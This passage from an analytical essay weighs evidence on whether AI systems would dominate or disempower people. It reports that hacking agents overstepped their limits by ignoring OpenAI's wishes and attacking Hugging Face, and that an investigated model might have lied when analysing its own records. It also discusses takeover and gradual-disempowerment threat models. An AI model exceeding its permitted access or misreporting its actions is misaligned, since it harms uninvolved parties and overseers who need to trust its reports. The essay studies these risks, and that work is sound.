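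The incident is weaker evidence about domination. The agents ignored the wishes of OpenAI and the rights of Hugging Face, but they didn't have humanity at their mercy, or even OpenAI, which shut the main model down afterwards. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, and their aim was to pass a test. That looks much more like indifference than a wish to rule. The incident does show that agents with a trivial goal can do serious harm to people who have nothing to do with that goal.

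The conditions also made this behaviour more likely. The agents were asked to hack under reduced safeguards, and investigators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task had little to gain by following the rules. People studied this episode because it went badly, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents with the same opportunity would do the same. Researchers would also need to count the runs in which agents could have contacted each other and didn't.

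The investigation had serious limits too. Its data came almost entirely from one week, and the investigators couldn't question the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators' admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

Even the people who know the evidence best can only guess at what it means more broadly. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt that the Hugging Face attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Her alarm is reasonable as a judgment about how fast agents are gaining the ability to organise, but the investigation didn't measure how far away a takeover is.

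### Models in charge of other models

Experiments could separate the effect of power from the effect of an unusual test. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes one called the Shepherd Test. In its example, a household robot is in charge of a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and an electronic pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the home runs. Researchers would watch whether it helped the weaker machines, controlled them, or neglected them when they became a nuisance, and would ask it to justify its choices.

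The paper presents this as a concept, so it supplies no evidence about how a model would behave. The standard for passing is also strange, because a system must show some care for the weaker agents but also score highly on controlling them and using them for its own ends, as humans do with livestock. A high score would show that the system could act as a dominant species, which gives little reason to trust it.

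*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) tested five real models, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in seven settings with other AI models. The study focuses on situations where one model directs another's work, experiments on it or reviews what it has done. The researchers looked for signs that a model considered the other's welfare for its own sake.

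They often found behaviour that fitted this description. Opus 4.8 showed the most, followed by Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate model that expressed distress. When it designed experiments on other models, it was also the most likely to include protections, such as a way for them to leave.

The regard had limits familiar from human history. Opus 4.8 showed more of it when helping meant giving up less, when the recipient was a larger model, and when the recipient expressed more distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both treated models of their own family better than others. This gives some support to the idea that AI systems could divide by family. If similar favouritism also affected how models treated people, it would be bad for the weaker and less similar party.

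This still isn't a good test of whether power leads AI to dominate. The recipients were AI models, not people, and Cassel and colleagues warn that they measured only apparent regard, since a model may be kind for some other reason. The factors they report are who the recipient was and what the model would have to give up to help. Neither of these papers gives a figure comparable to the share of student leaders who enriched themselves. To isolate the effect of power, an experimenter would have to give the same model more or less control over the same recipient, as Bendahan and colleagues did with their students.

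### When AI no longer needs human work

Richards and colleagues are reassured mainly by AI's dependence on people. Humans mine and ship the metals, build the chip factories and power stations, and lay the cables. They argue that a superintelligent AI would understand this and would protect humanity as people should protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could treat people as superfluous only if machines did all of this work. They expect that to take a long time, because robots are improving more slowly than software, and they think each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

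An AI system that depends on human workers probably wouldn't exterminate humanity soon, but it could still dominate people. Landowners in the American South needed Black workers and still took away their votes. An AI system that needed miners and electricians would have a reason to keep them working, but little reason to let them decide anything, and it might not need everyone else. Bengio and colleagues add that a system without robots could still pay people, persuade them or hack the infrastructure they rely on.

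It is also doubtful that people would use their chances to intervene, even if they saw each one coming. Each step towards full automation would probably make money for somebody. A government that stopped its own companies from automating mines and ports could expect other countries to automate theirs anyway.

The pace of change makes it harder to decide which historical patterns carry over to AI. Grace and Young describe an argument that people need time to make meaningful choices, so they could lose control because events moved too fast. Restraints on the powerful have often taken decades to build, as in the British campaign against slavery. If AI systems went from useful assistants to the dominant power in ten years, a campaign that slow would still be unfinished.

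One reasonable reply, which Grace and Young also list, is that AI could help people understand events and make decisions faster, so the speed of human institutions isn't fixed. A parliament with good AI advisers might study a bill in a day. But some delays exist so that people can object, persuade each other and change their minds, and an adviser can't do all of that for them. Rapid change also worsens the commitment problem.

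### Losing influence without a fight

In most of these scenarios, AI systems take something that people want to keep. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different possibility in 2025, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, and that institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes as AI takes over these roles. People could then lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power.

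Suppose AI eventually does most of the work in a country where the government takes 30% of all income in tax.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 20,000 |
| People's income | 100 | 180 |
| Government revenue | 30 | 6,000 |
| Revenue from taxing people | 30 | 54 |

People are 80% richer than before AI, but they receive only 0.9% of the country's income and supply the same share of the government's revenue. A general strike could have bankrupted the government before AI, but now it would barely reduce revenue. If machines also did the work of soldiers and police, the government wouldn't need people to obey its orders either.

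The history of the vote gives this argument some support. Elites extended the vote because they feared the people excluded from it and because they were competing for supporters. Both motives depended on excluded people being able to help or harm somebody powerful. Earlier machines didn't remove that ability. Power looms ruined Britain's handloom weavers, but factories, mines and armies still needed the weavers' children and grandchildren, who eventually got the vote.

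Oil is a closer comparison. Many political scientists have argued that rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their subjects more easily because they don't depend on taxing them. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and army.

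Critics question whether doing less of the work means losing control. Grace and Young list the objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. Companies are more competent than any individual customer, yet customers can watch how a company behaves and switch to a competitor. People could treat AI systems the same way. An owner with a trustworthy AI adviser could ask it whether she was losing influence and what to do about it.

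The reply is that ownership and choice work only while people can tell good service from bad. Grace and Young compare people surrounded by advanced AI to a child king, who has official power but knows so much less than his advisers that he struggles to act in his own interest. He can dismiss an adviser, but he needs another adviser to tell him whether he should. Even if the advisers are trustworthy, people might each sensibly hand over one decision after another and end up with a combined result that few of them would have chosen.

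Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objects that its definition of disempowerment is too vague. It could cover a world in which people received less than 1% of global income but had a high standard of living. He argues that many people would gladly accept that world, and that giving it the same name as slavery or extinction would be misleading.

He is right that the outcomes are very different, and, as Hanson's comparison with retirement suggests, a small share of income isn't a harm in itself. But a retired person usually has a vote, relatives who will object if someone robs her, and a government that needs the goodwill of people like her. In the example above, people would keep their 180 only as long as whoever controlled the other 19,820 chose not to take it.
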